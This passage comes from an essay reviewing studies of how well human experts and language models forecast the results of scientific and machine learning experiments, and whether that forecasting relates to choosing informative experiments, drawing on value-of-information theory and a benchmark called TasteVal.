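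Each forecaster also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Since the experts' overall average was 20%, they can have given the top rating to no more than about a fifth of the questions.

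The models also did better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, so the ratings reflected something about the experiments and not just how much each expert knew. Knowing which results are predictable is valuable in research even when most forecasts are poor, because researchers can't safely skip experiments without it.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of up to 16 related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. Half of the hypotheses were true. Two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the true hypothesis a higher probability than the false one in about 75% of comparisons. But their probabilities were generally too low, so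 their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

Training on proper scoring rules fixed much of this. The best version of a smaller open model reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time. But when Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. If the same holds for people, a good forecaster in one field can still give sensible probabilities in another, but will be worse at judging which hypotheses are true there.

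### Forecasts of single experiments

By late 2026, researchers were asking much stronger models to predict numerical results, not just to choose between two ideas. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to working solutions for eight machine learning problems, such as estimating taxi fares or recognising dog breeds. The researchers carried out all 288 changes, and 269 gave usable results. Five models then read each proposal along with the code and predicted the new score.

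Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions of the size of the change had an R² of 0.49, meaning that predictions and outcomes shared about half of their variation. The correlation is the square root of R², here 0.7. If predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves, the idea with the highest forecast will on average beat the average idea by 70% as much as the best idea does. For the weakest model, Kimi K3, R² was 0.13 and the corresponding figure is 36%.

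All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. This wouldn't matter to an AI agent that used the forecasts to rank its ideas, since shrinking every forecast by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. But it would matter for decisions like the redesign in the long-document example, where a small chance of a very large gain has to justify a month of work.

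Accuracy also varied widely between problems. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on classifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier and predicted that it would make the results worse. Opus 5.5 also forecast a drop, of 1.3 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.0.

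Bansal and colleagues had no human forecasters, so their study can't show whether an experienced engineer would have done better than the models. They also ran each change only once, so some of the variation the models failed to predict was probably chance. No forecaster can eliminate that part of the error. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this kind of error in a similar test by repeating 24 experiments nine times each.

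The study does avoid a problem that can make predictions of a score look more skilled than they are, because it forecasts changes in the score instead. Anyone who knows that most solutions to a problem score about 0.9 can predict the next score fairly well without understanding the experiment. *MLE-World* (2026), which trained a model to predict the outcomes of machine learning programs, found that such general statistics about a task alone predicted many of the scores.

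Forecasting can also start once an experiment is under way, when researchers have to decide whether to let it finish. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first 20% of real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced error compared with repeating the last value seen, so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. The best language model scored 0.66 on smooth curves, hardly better than the 0.62 of a curve-fitting program that had no information about the experiment itself. On the noisy curves typical of reinforcement learning, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitter in the main comparison. About a third of that advantage came from reading the experiment's description and code.

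Understanding mattered most when the early results contained no clue. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the first 20% of each run, which was all the forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, the two best language models correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in this way. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point would have been right for 46% of the pairs.

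### What published results leave out

Most of these datasets come from published work, which is a biased sample of what researchers try. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 new ideas and publishes only the 20 that beat the existing method. A forecaster who always predicts that the new idea will win would be right about every published result but only 20% of all the ideas tested, and researchers have to decide what to run before they know which ideas will succeed.

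Wen's team took both ideas in a pair from the same paper, because scores from different papers may not be comparable. This makes the comparisons fairer, but it limits the dataset to ideas whose results somebody thought worth writing up. The team's check on newer and older ideas helps but can't fully solve this problem. When the older idea wins in a published paper, the losing idea is probably another baseline, not the one the paper was written to promote. The dataset therefore contains few cases of a researcher's own promising idea failing, which is what researchers most need to foresee.

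The datasets also leave out close calls. Wen's team dropped ties, and Mule's team kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least about 0.8 of the leaderboard's standard deviation. In real research, many ideas make almost no difference. Many of the changes that Bansal and colleagues tested moved the score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the models predicted the direction of these small changes less reliably.

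Hindsight may have improved the descriptions too. Authors describe a method after learning which components and settings work, whereas a researcher deciding what to try may have only a rough plan. Removing the results from the summary leaves in the choices that the authors made because of them. This also applies to the 33 unpublished pairs, since Wen's team took those descriptions from papers written after the experiments.

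Some studies avoid part of the bias. Replication markets start from published findings, but the organisers report every replication, successful or not. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers spend more than 100 hours each carrying out randomly assigned ideas, so nobody could choose only the ideas they believed in. The unpublished outcomes that Wen's team used appear to come from this project. To include failures, Bansal's team told the models to make half of their proposals plausible changes that would lower the score.

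Failures may also be harder to forecast than successes. Zhao's team included training runs that eventually failed, and none of the language models or curve-fitting methods could reliably predict which runs those would be. A system trained and tested on published successes could look very accurate and still do little to help researchers avoid spending months on projects that fail.

### What near-chance experts imply

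The 48.9% could mean that NLP researchers lack taste, at least the tactical kind. A defender of the prediction view could accept this and argue that most researchers are poor judges of which method will work, and that the field progresses because thousands of people try things and publish what succeeds. The experts also seem to have had little shared sense of what makes a method good, which fits this view. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with the majority 69% of the time, if each person's own vote counts toward it.

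Strong agreement wouldn't have proved much either. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which works better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that experts in improving web pages predicted the winners with 48.5% accuracy, and that the majority vote of 15 experts was right on 24 of 50 tests. Yet these experts agreed with each other so often that their 15 votes amounted to fewer than two independent opinions. They shared a taste in web pages, but it didn't help them predict which page would win.

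Experts can predict some results better than chance. They did so clearly on replications and on BrainBench, and slightly on SciPredict. The near-chance score comes from one study with 45 difficult pairs, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the experts' true accuracy could be 60%.

Another possibility is that researchers had already used their taste to filter out weak ideas before the test began. Both ideas in a pair were good enough for somebody to develop, test and publish. If researchers are good at rejecting hopeless ideas early, the remaining ones will differ mainly in ways that researchers can't detect. Similarly, entrance exam marks predict university grades much less well among admitted students, who all did well in the exam, than they would among everyone who applied. A fairer test of the experts would mix published ideas with ones that researchers considered and dropped.

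Their taste might also consist of something other than predicting which ideas will succeed. The SciPredict experts were no better than the models at predicting results, but they were far better at recognising which results were predictable. Choosing between two finished proposals also gives a researcher no chance to combine them, suggest a third, or object that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. If taste consists of skills like these, someone could have excellent taste and still do badly on Wen's test, which would undermine the two strongest claims about accuracy and taste.

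The experts in Wen's study may also have lacked information they normally use. They had two summaries and about nine minutes, whereas a researcher deciding what to try next has usually seen dozens of related experiments in the same code, knows which settings are fragile, and can run a small pilot. This kind of context helps language models. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, seeing related runs cut the error of forecasts on smooth curves by 39%. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* found that records of past experiments improved predictions. Hiding the code from Bansal's forecasters made the three strongest models less accurate.

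However, when Sehwag and colleagues gave models background knowledge that experts had selected from earlier papers, accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points. Records of closely related experiments may be more useful than general facts about the field. If so, much of a researcher's ability to predict results comes from local knowledge of a particular set-up, and a test built from published summaries can't measure that knowledge. None of these studies asked researchers to forecast the next experiments in their own laboratories, using their own notes, which is when they use their taste.

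## Is the experiment with the most predictable result the one worth running?

Critics of the prediction view argue that researchers run experiments to learn something, so a researcher who could forecast a result perfectly would have no reason to run the experiment, however good the result. They conclude that taste is a sense of which experiments will be informative, which is a different skill from predicting results.

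The five experiments on long documents illustrate the difference. For each one, the table gives the good predictor's forecast, the Brier score the predictor should expect (lower is better), and the uncertainty about the result in bits. That uncertainty is the most we can expect to learn from an experiment with two possible results.

| Experiment | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Most it could teach (bits) |
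|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a published test | 95% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Redesign the model | 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Move the passage | 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Retrain on longer texts | 40% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Pad with blank filler | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The easier an experiment's result is to predict, the less we could learn from running it. Someone who wanted a good forecasting record, and could choose which experiments to forecast, would choose the repeat and avoid the filler. But the last column gives only an upper limit on what we could learn. We can't tell from the 50% forecast whether we would learn a full bit from the filler experiment or nothing.

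### Two ways to value an experiment

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out what information is worth to a decision-maker in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity before the decision. The most the clairvoyant's help can be worth is the difference it makes to the expected result:

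value of information = sum over results of P(result) × (expected value of the best action after that result) − expected value of the best action now

In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and its competitors' lowest bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning the cost before bidding would add only 0.01, while learning the competitors' lowest bid would add 0.28, 27 times as much. The range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, so the amount of uncertainty can't explain the difference. Knowing the competitors' lowest bid is worth more because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract.

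The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value, and Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who sees a result before acting can choose the best action for that result, and can still take the action they would have chosen without it. The expected value is zero if the result is already certain, or if every possible result would lead to the same action. Frank Ramsey had earlier sketched the theorem in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it in a 1931 paper, which Torsell (2024) recovered in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

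Research often fails to meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the experiment is free, but real experiments aren't. It also assumes that the experiment doesn't change the thing under study. Skyrms recalls a film scene that breaks this condition, in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The theorem further assumes that people know they will interpret the result correctly and act on it. A researcher who would explain away an unwelcome result gains nothing from an experiment that could produce one. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs are imprecise, which would include a researcher who puts the redesign's chance "somewhere between 5% and 20%".

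Howard's formula requires a decision. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, had already proposed a measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world. It uses Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, which for a set of hypotheses with probabilities p is the sum of −p log₂ p. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a hypothesis that is certain has an entropy of 0. Lindley's measure, now called expected information gain, is:

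expected information gain = uncertainty about the hypothesis now − average uncertainty about it after the result

The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives an equivalent form that is more useful here:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty about the result if the hypothesis were known

This is why the last column of the table, which contains only the uncertainty about the result, is an upper limit on the gain. The gain is that uncertainty minus whatever would remain even if the researcher knew which hypothesis was true.

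### Two forecasters with the same score

Suppose models do badly on long documents because of either the length itself or distracting content, and the two explanations are equally likely. The filler experiment has a positive result if blank filler hurts performance as much as real text does. Forecaster X gives a positive result a probability of 0.9 if length is the cause and 0.1 if content is. Forecaster Y suspects that models react to blank filler in ways that have little to do with either explanation, and gives a positive result a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

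Asked how the experiment will turn out, they give the same forecast:

X: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Y: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Both therefore get a Brier score of 0.25, whatever happens. No other scoring rule would separate them either, because they stated the same number.

But they expect to learn very different amounts. If the result is positive, X will raise the probability that length is to blame from 0.5 to 0.9, since 0.45 of the total 0.5 chance of a positive result comes from that explanation. If the result is negative, X will be 90% sure that content is to blame. Either way, X's remaining uncertainty will be

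−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

X started with 1 bit of uncertainty and so expects to gain 0.53 bits. Y expects to gain nothing, because Y will still consider the two explanations equally likely after either result.

The same difference appears when the researcher has to act on one of the explanations. Suppose she must choose one and build a repair based on it, and that the repair is worth 10 units if the explanation is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without the experiment, both forecasters expect 5 units. With it, X would choose whichever explanation the result favoured and be right 90% of the time, for an expected 9 units. The experiment is therefore worth 4 units to X and nothing to Y, who expects 5 with or without it.

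X and Y can't both be right about the experiment. If Y is the one who understands blank filler, X's enthusiasm isn't good taste, and X would spend a month on the experiment only to end up 90% confident in an explanation that still had a 50% chance of being right. The example shows only that we can't tell from the forecast of the result who has the better judgment.

### Uncertain results can be worthless too

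The experiment with the least predictable result is sometimes the best one to run. *Optimal experimental design* describes a strategy called maximum entropy sampling, which picks the experiment with the most uncertain result. This maximises expected information gain if the measurement noise is the same in every experiment. But noise usually varies, and then the strategy can favour experiments just because their measurements are noisy.

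A coin flip is the extreme case, because its result is as uncertain as a two-way result can be, yet we learn nothing from it about long documents. Knuteson's *A Quantitative Measure of Experimental Scientific Merit* (2007) uses the same example in proposing that physicists rank experiments by expected information gain. Heads is just as likely whether or not the Higgs boson exists, so the flip has no merit as a test for it. Y thinks of the filler experiment in the same way.

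The SciPredict experts could tell which results were predictable, but a researcher needs more than that. This skill alone wouldn't help them distinguish an unpredictable result that bears on a question from one that is just noise.

Knuteson's estimates for real experiments show how far the uncertainty about a result can exceed the information the experiment is expected to provide. Before the Higgs boson was found, Knuteson gave it a 95% chance of existing, and gave the Tevatron collider near Chicago a 10% chance of detecting it if it did. The uncertainty about what the Tevatron would detect was about 0.45 bits, but the expected information gain about whether the particle existed was less than 0.01 bits. The collider would most likely detect nothing, which would hardly change anyone's mind, and a detection would confirm what physicists already believed. A search that Knuteson thought 99.999%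 certain to confirm existing theory scored about 0.0002 bits. The highest of these scores, 0.68 bits, went to an experiment on whether particles called muons can turn into electrons, because it had an 18% chance of a surprise and would settle the question either way.

These rankings also expose a weakness in counting bits. Using the same numbers, an experiment guaranteed to settle whether the Higgs boson exists would have been worth only 0.29 bits, less than half as much as the muon experiment. Knuteson acknowledged that such results often contradict accepted wisdom in the field. One likely reason is that bits measure how much uncertainty an experiment removes, not how much that uncertainty matters. Howard had complained that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, then under Shannon's theory, learning of either provides the same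 amount of information. Statisticians haven't agreed on a single replacement. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no universal agreement even on what qualifies as a valid measure.

An informative experiment can be useless for a decision. Suppose that a repair for length would still be worth 10 units if length is the cause, but a repair for content would be worth only 1 unit if content is the cause. After a negative result, X would think length had only a 10% chance of being the cause, but the length repair would still have the higher expected value, at 1 unit against 0.9 for the content repair. X would learn 0.53 bits from the experiment but build the same repair as without it.

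A predictable experiment can be worth running. Suppose a laboratory is about to build a large project on the published result. The project will gain 20 units if the result is right and lose 200 if it is wrong, so going ahead has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9 units. If the repeat would settle whether the result is right, the laboratory could cancel the project whenever the repeat failed, and would expect 0.95 × 20 = 19 units. The repeat is therefore worth 10 units, two and a half times what the filler experiment is worth to X, although it would yield only about half as much information. Researchers with taste avoid experiments that couldn't change anything they care about. A near-certain result is often a sign of such an experiment, but the objection is wrong if it means that these researchers avoid predictable experiments in general.

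### Information per hour

Neither measure accounts for how long the experiment takes. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time. Steinhardt used to start projects with the easiest parts, then find that a hard part was impossible and have to throw the rest away.

Suppose a project has two parts, and both must succeed. The easy part takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while the hard part takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the first part fails, the researcher can skip the second. Starting with the easy part therefore saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, while starting with the hard part saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. So the researcher should start with the easy part, even though its result is much more predictable. If the hard part took only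 two hours, starting with the easy part would save just 12 minutes on average, and the researcher should start with the hard part instead.

That calculation assumes that failures come to light only at the end. Steinhardt also considers the case where a part can fail at any moment, at a constant rate:

failure rate = −ln(probability of success) / time

The easy part then has a failure rate of about 0.21 per hour and the hard part 0.23, so it is slightly better to do the hard part first. The best order can therefore depend on how each part would fail as well as how likely it is to fail.

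Neither calculation measures information in bits. Steinhardt measures it by the time it saves, which makes the rule a version of Howard's value of information. The rule needs more inputs than Howard's formula because the researcher must also forecast how long each part will take. Steinhardt warns that the probabilities are invented and that real ones will be rough, but says time estimates improve to an average error of about 30% within weeks of practice.

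Steinhardt also advises looking for a quick check on each part before completing any of them. X might spend a day trying the filler on a few documents before committing a month to it. If this pilot pointed to the right explanation only 70% of the time, it would still raise X's expected payoff from 5 units to 7. That gain of 2 units is half the value of the full experiment, for about a twentieth of the working time. A researcher who looked only for the most predictable experiment, or only for the most informative one, would overlook the pilot.

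According to the essay, failures also often teach little because someone who tries an idea and fails may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. Suppose the idea behind the redesign has an even chance of being sound, and that a sound idea has a 20% chance of working on the first attempt, while an unsound one never works. The overall chance of success is then 10%, as forecast. If the redesign fails, the probability that the idea is sound falls only from 50% to 44%. The expected information gain is about 0.11 bits, less than a quarter of the limit in the table. The researcher would probably learn too little to justify trying the redesign, though the benefits of a success still might.

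Some evidence suggests that laboratories choose projects partly for what they will learn. Zhuo (2025), in *Exploitation vs. Exploration in Research Labs*, modelled their decisions as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between playing the slot machine that has paid best so far and trying others to learn how well they pay. In another version of the study, *Exploit or Explore?*, simulated laboratories that never explored produced substantially less work and received far fewer citations. Zhuo notes that such simulations are only as good as their assumptions about the structure of the problem. They also concern how laboratories divide their resources, and don't test whether any individual could tell which experiment would be informative.

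### The defender's reply

A defender of the prediction view can accept all of this and still claim that taste is prediction. Every number in the example of X and Y came from a probability. X expected 0.53 bits because X believed that filler would do as much damage as real text 90% of the time if length was the cause and 10% of the time if content was. Both beliefs are forecasts, conditional on a hypothesis. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) makes the general point that defining an experiment's expected information gain requires only a way to simulate hypotheses and results together, and the rest can be calculated.

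On this reply, the objection shows only that X and Y were asked too crude a question. They disagree about the fact of how the filler's effect depends on the cause of the problem, and one of them may be badly wrong. Someone who knew how every result depended on every hypothesis, and how likely each hypothesis was, could calculate which experiment would be most informative. They would never mistake a coin flip for a useful test or repeat an experiment for no reason. If they also knew the payoffs, they could calculate the value of information.

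The statistician José-Miguel Bernardo showed in 1979 that Lindley's measure equals the expected improvement in a researcher's score when the researcher reports probabilities for the hypotheses and is scored with the logarithmic rule. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from the same idea. Using base-2 logarithms, X's expected score is −1 before the experiment and −0.47 afterwards. The improvement of 0.53 is the expected information gain. So a researcher with a feel for which experiments are informative also has a feel for which ones should improve their forecasts of the thing in question.

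This reply defeats the objection in its simplest form, because nobody can estimate how much an experiment will teach without predicting how its results depend on the truth. But it also changes the prediction view, which now requires accuracy about those many dependencies as well as about the results. Whether a forecasting record is evidence of that kind of accuracy is a separate question.

### What a forecasting record reveals

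Forecasts of single results are very weak evidence of it. X's and Y's forecasts of 0.5 are both averages over the two explanations, and many other pairs of beliefs have the same average. Someone who thought a positive result was certain if length was to blame, and impossible if content was, would also forecast 0.5, and would expect the experiment to be worth a full bit of information and 5 units. A forecast of 0.5 is therefore compatible with the experiment being worth anything from nothing to the most that any experiment could be worth in this decision. Most of the accuracy figures for people and AI models are based on forecasts of single results.

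Sets of conditional forecasts do better. The researcher may never learn which explanation is true, but can use something observable in its place, such as whether the repair for length works. Suppose the repair works only if length is to blame. X and Y could then each forecast its success twice, once assuming a positive result from the filler experiment and once assuming a negative one. X would answer 0.9 and 0.1, and Y would answer 0.5 both times. Combined with the forecast for the filler experiment itself, these answers imply that X expects 0.53 bits of information from the experiment and Y expects none.

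X's and Y's forecasts can also be scored. If X is right about the filler, X's expected Brier score on the repair is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for Y. If Y is right, X's expected score is 0.41, because X will be confidently wrong half the time. Over ten separate experiments with the same disagreement, X would get the better total about 93% of the time if X's beliefs were correct, and only about 5% of the time if Y's were. A modest number of well-chosen questions could therefore distinguish X from Y, which would be impossible if both forecast 0.5 on every question, however many there were.

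Igoe and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave models the results of related experiments and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was. But expected information gain depends on how far either result would move the forecaster, and forecasts based only on results that actually occurred don't show how far the opposite results would have moved it.

Even a full set of conditional forecasts can be only partly checked. The filler experiment has one result, so only one of X's two forecasts for the repair can be scored. If the researcher ran all five experiments, each with two possible results, X would need a separate forecast for the repair after each of the 32 combinations of results, and 31 of those forecasts would never resolve. When the experiments are similar, a defender can reasonably answer that good scores on the forecasts that do resolve are evidence about the others.

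The calculation also depends on which question the experiment is meant to answer. A coin flip gives no information about whether the Higgs boson exists, but it gives a full bit to someone who wants to know how the coin will land. Knuteson had to decide which differences in knowledge counted, and included whether the Higgs boson exists but not what its mass might be. Knuteson saw little difficulty in this because physicists largely agree on which problems are important. Where researchers don't agree, even if they knew exactly how results depend on hypotheses, they would still have to decide which hypotheses are worth distinguishing.

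### Taste that goes out of date

Oliver Sourbut's account of research as exploration suggests that beliefs about how results depend on hypotheses don't stay accurate. Sourbut says that research progresses faster when people run more experiments, learn more from each one, or choose better ones. Taste and deliberate planning both contribute to the choice. But even an extremely fast and knowledgeable reasoner would need experiments to make new discoveries, and experience of a field to know which ones to run. Some habits, such as open-mindedness, carry over from one field to another, but the feel for which experiments will be informative mostly does not.

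Sourbut therefore compares taste to capital that loses value as a field changes, slowly in steady fields and quickly in fast-moving ones such as AI. A researcher who learned how blank filler affects one generation of models may be wrong about its effect on the next.

For the prediction view, this means an excellent forecasting record may reflect a skill the researcher no longer has. The risk is greatest for the most important experiments, because they are run to find out what nobody yet knows. The biology models may have had a similar problem, though the change was in subject rather than time. In an unfamiliar area, they kept their calibration but lost much of their ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

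A defender can reply that this is an argument for scoring forecasts. If a researcher's taste goes out of date, their forecasts should get worse too, and a record of recent forecasts may reveal the decline within months, long before anyone could see it in the researcher's choice of projects. But the record would have to include conditional forecasts. Otherwise, if models changed so that blank filler no longer distinguished between the two explanations, X could keep forecasting 0.5 for each new filler experiment and get the same score as before.

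## Do better predictors choose better experiments?

Testing whether good forecasters also choose good experiments requires measuring both abilities in the same people or AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn have come closest to doing this. In October 2026 they published TasteVal, a benchmark of how well models choose and interpret experiments, along with a test of how well models predict results on four of its eight tasks.

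### How TasteVal measures choice

The tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one that they had left out. It supplies about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese to 12 million of Zulu. The researcher picks 500 million tokens to train a small language model, which is scored on how well it predicts text in all nine languages, weighted equally. An experiment might test how often to repeat the Zulu text, or how much spam to filter out.

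The coding agent that runs the experiments is always Claude Opus 4.8, and a monitor rejects any description vague enough to leave research decisions to this agent. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. The model receives its solutions' scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from another set that is kept hidden from it.

For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and none was allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task.

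The compute multiplier is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of whichever did worse. Suppose an expert and a model each use 40 hours. The expert makes 90% of their total improvement in the first 10 hours, and the model takes all 40 to reach that level. The model's multiplier is then 10/40 = 0.25.

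The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing as the experts. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers vary so much between tasks. The next best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure. The multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

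Final scores have grown much more slowly than the multiplier. Opus 5.5's multiplier is eight times that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025 and had a multiplier of 0.28. But GPT-5.2 had already achieved 70% as much improvement over a naive solution as the experts, and Opus 5.5 achieved 114%, which is only 1.6 times as much. Measured this way, the models' performance doubles every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be true because a slightly better solution can save a lot of computing when progress slows late in an attempt, as it did for the expert who spent 30 hours on the last 10%.

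Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had succeeded by inventing new methods. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions. It found no inventions, meaning solutions with at least one component that had no precedent in the literature. Most solutions from attempts with a multiplier of at least 0.5 combined known components. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, including experiments that failed, contained no inventions either. The experts didn't invent anything in their solutions either, 72% of which combined known components and 20% of which followed an existing recipe. TasteVal therefore mostly measures skill at picking, combining and adjusting known methods. Prediction should be especially useful for this, because the main uncertainty is how well a known method will work on a new problem.

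### Predicting results on the same tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction on 1,173 experiments that models and experts had proposed during 120 TasteVal attempts. The forecasting model read a description of the task and the experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, then predicted the new experiment's score.

They divided each prediction's error by the average amount scores had changed from one experiment to the next. If scores had changed by an average of 2 points, a prediction that was off by 1 point would have an error of 0.5. Always predicting the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores when repeated.

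Models now have an error of about 0.41, having closed half the gap between repeating the last score and this noise floor. Repeating the best score so far is a better naive guess, and models have closed about 43% of the gap between that and the floor. They may be closer to the limit than this, because the floor leaves out differences in how the coding agent might carry out the same description. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted curve continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

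### Comparing the two trends

At 0.05 a year, the prediction error would have fallen by only about 0.04 while the compute multiplier rose eightfold. These changes can't be compared directly, so they don't show that models learned to choose much better without learning to predict much better. The multiplier is a ratio with no upper limit, while the error can't fall below the floor. The multiplier also magnifies small differences in the quality of solutions. The final scores, which don't magnify these differences, show no clear acceleration.

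Even if the two trends had matched, this wouldn't have shown that predicting well leads to choosing well. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a rising multiplier would also match their progress in chemistry or translation. Jaffe and Sherburn plot both measures against release dates, but they don't test, in the main text or the appendices, whether the models that predict best also choose best.

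They do compare the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' general ability. Two straight lines, one for models released before GPT-5.2 and one for later models, account for 95% of the variation in the leading models' multipliers on a logarithmic scale. That leaves little variation for a separate forecasting skill to explain. Forecasting may still matter as part of general ability, but to see its effect, we would need models that predict unusually well or badly for their general ability.

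The five models whose forecasts Bansal and colleagues tested were also tested on TasteVal. For each model, the table shows how much variation its predictions shared with the results (R²), alongside its compute multiplier on TasteVal.

| Model | R² of predictions | Compute multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) |
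| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) |

The five models rank in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 120. This is suggestive because the two teams used different tasks, but the multipliers of the top three are too uncertain for their order to mean much. The main gap is between those three and the other two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The same two models would come last on both measures by chance one time in ten. Both models probably also trail the others in general ability, which could explain both results.

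Bansal's team also recorded how often the models' own proposals worked. When asked for changes that would improve a score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally good forecasters, correctly predicting the direction of 78% and 76% of all changes. They also did equally well when asked for changes that would lower the score, with only 15% of each model's proposals raising it. So Fable 5.1 seems to have been better at finding improvements for reasons its forecasting accuracy doesn't explain. But GPT-6 Astra may simply have taken more risks for larger gains, which a success rate doesn't measure, and each rate comes from only about 48 proposals.

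### What good experimenters did

Jaffe and Sherburn's records of individual attempts suggest how forecasting might help. They set up a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had generated 200,000 tokens or received the result. This version often wrote down numerical predictions and criteria for stopping an experiment early in advance. It cancelled about 15% of its experiments, compared with 6% for the standard version.

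The version with extra thinking also used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the standard version, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Even if it did, the gain may have come from the model's much wider literature search rather than from its predictions. GPT-6 Astra cancelled fewer than 1% of its experiments and still did well, so stopping experiments early can't be essential.

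Other tests of thinking time give mixed evidence. In the standard setup, raising Opus 5.0's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its multiplier from 0.58 to 1.29. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* tested what appears to be the same model on forecasting. There, the same change raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results only from 0.61 to 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. This suggests that thinking longer improves choices mostly in ways other than better forecasting, perhaps through better analysis of finished experiments. However, Bansal's team found a larger effect on forecasting in Opus 5.5, whose R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 with more reasoning.

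In their first experiment, the strongest human experts measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and they later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

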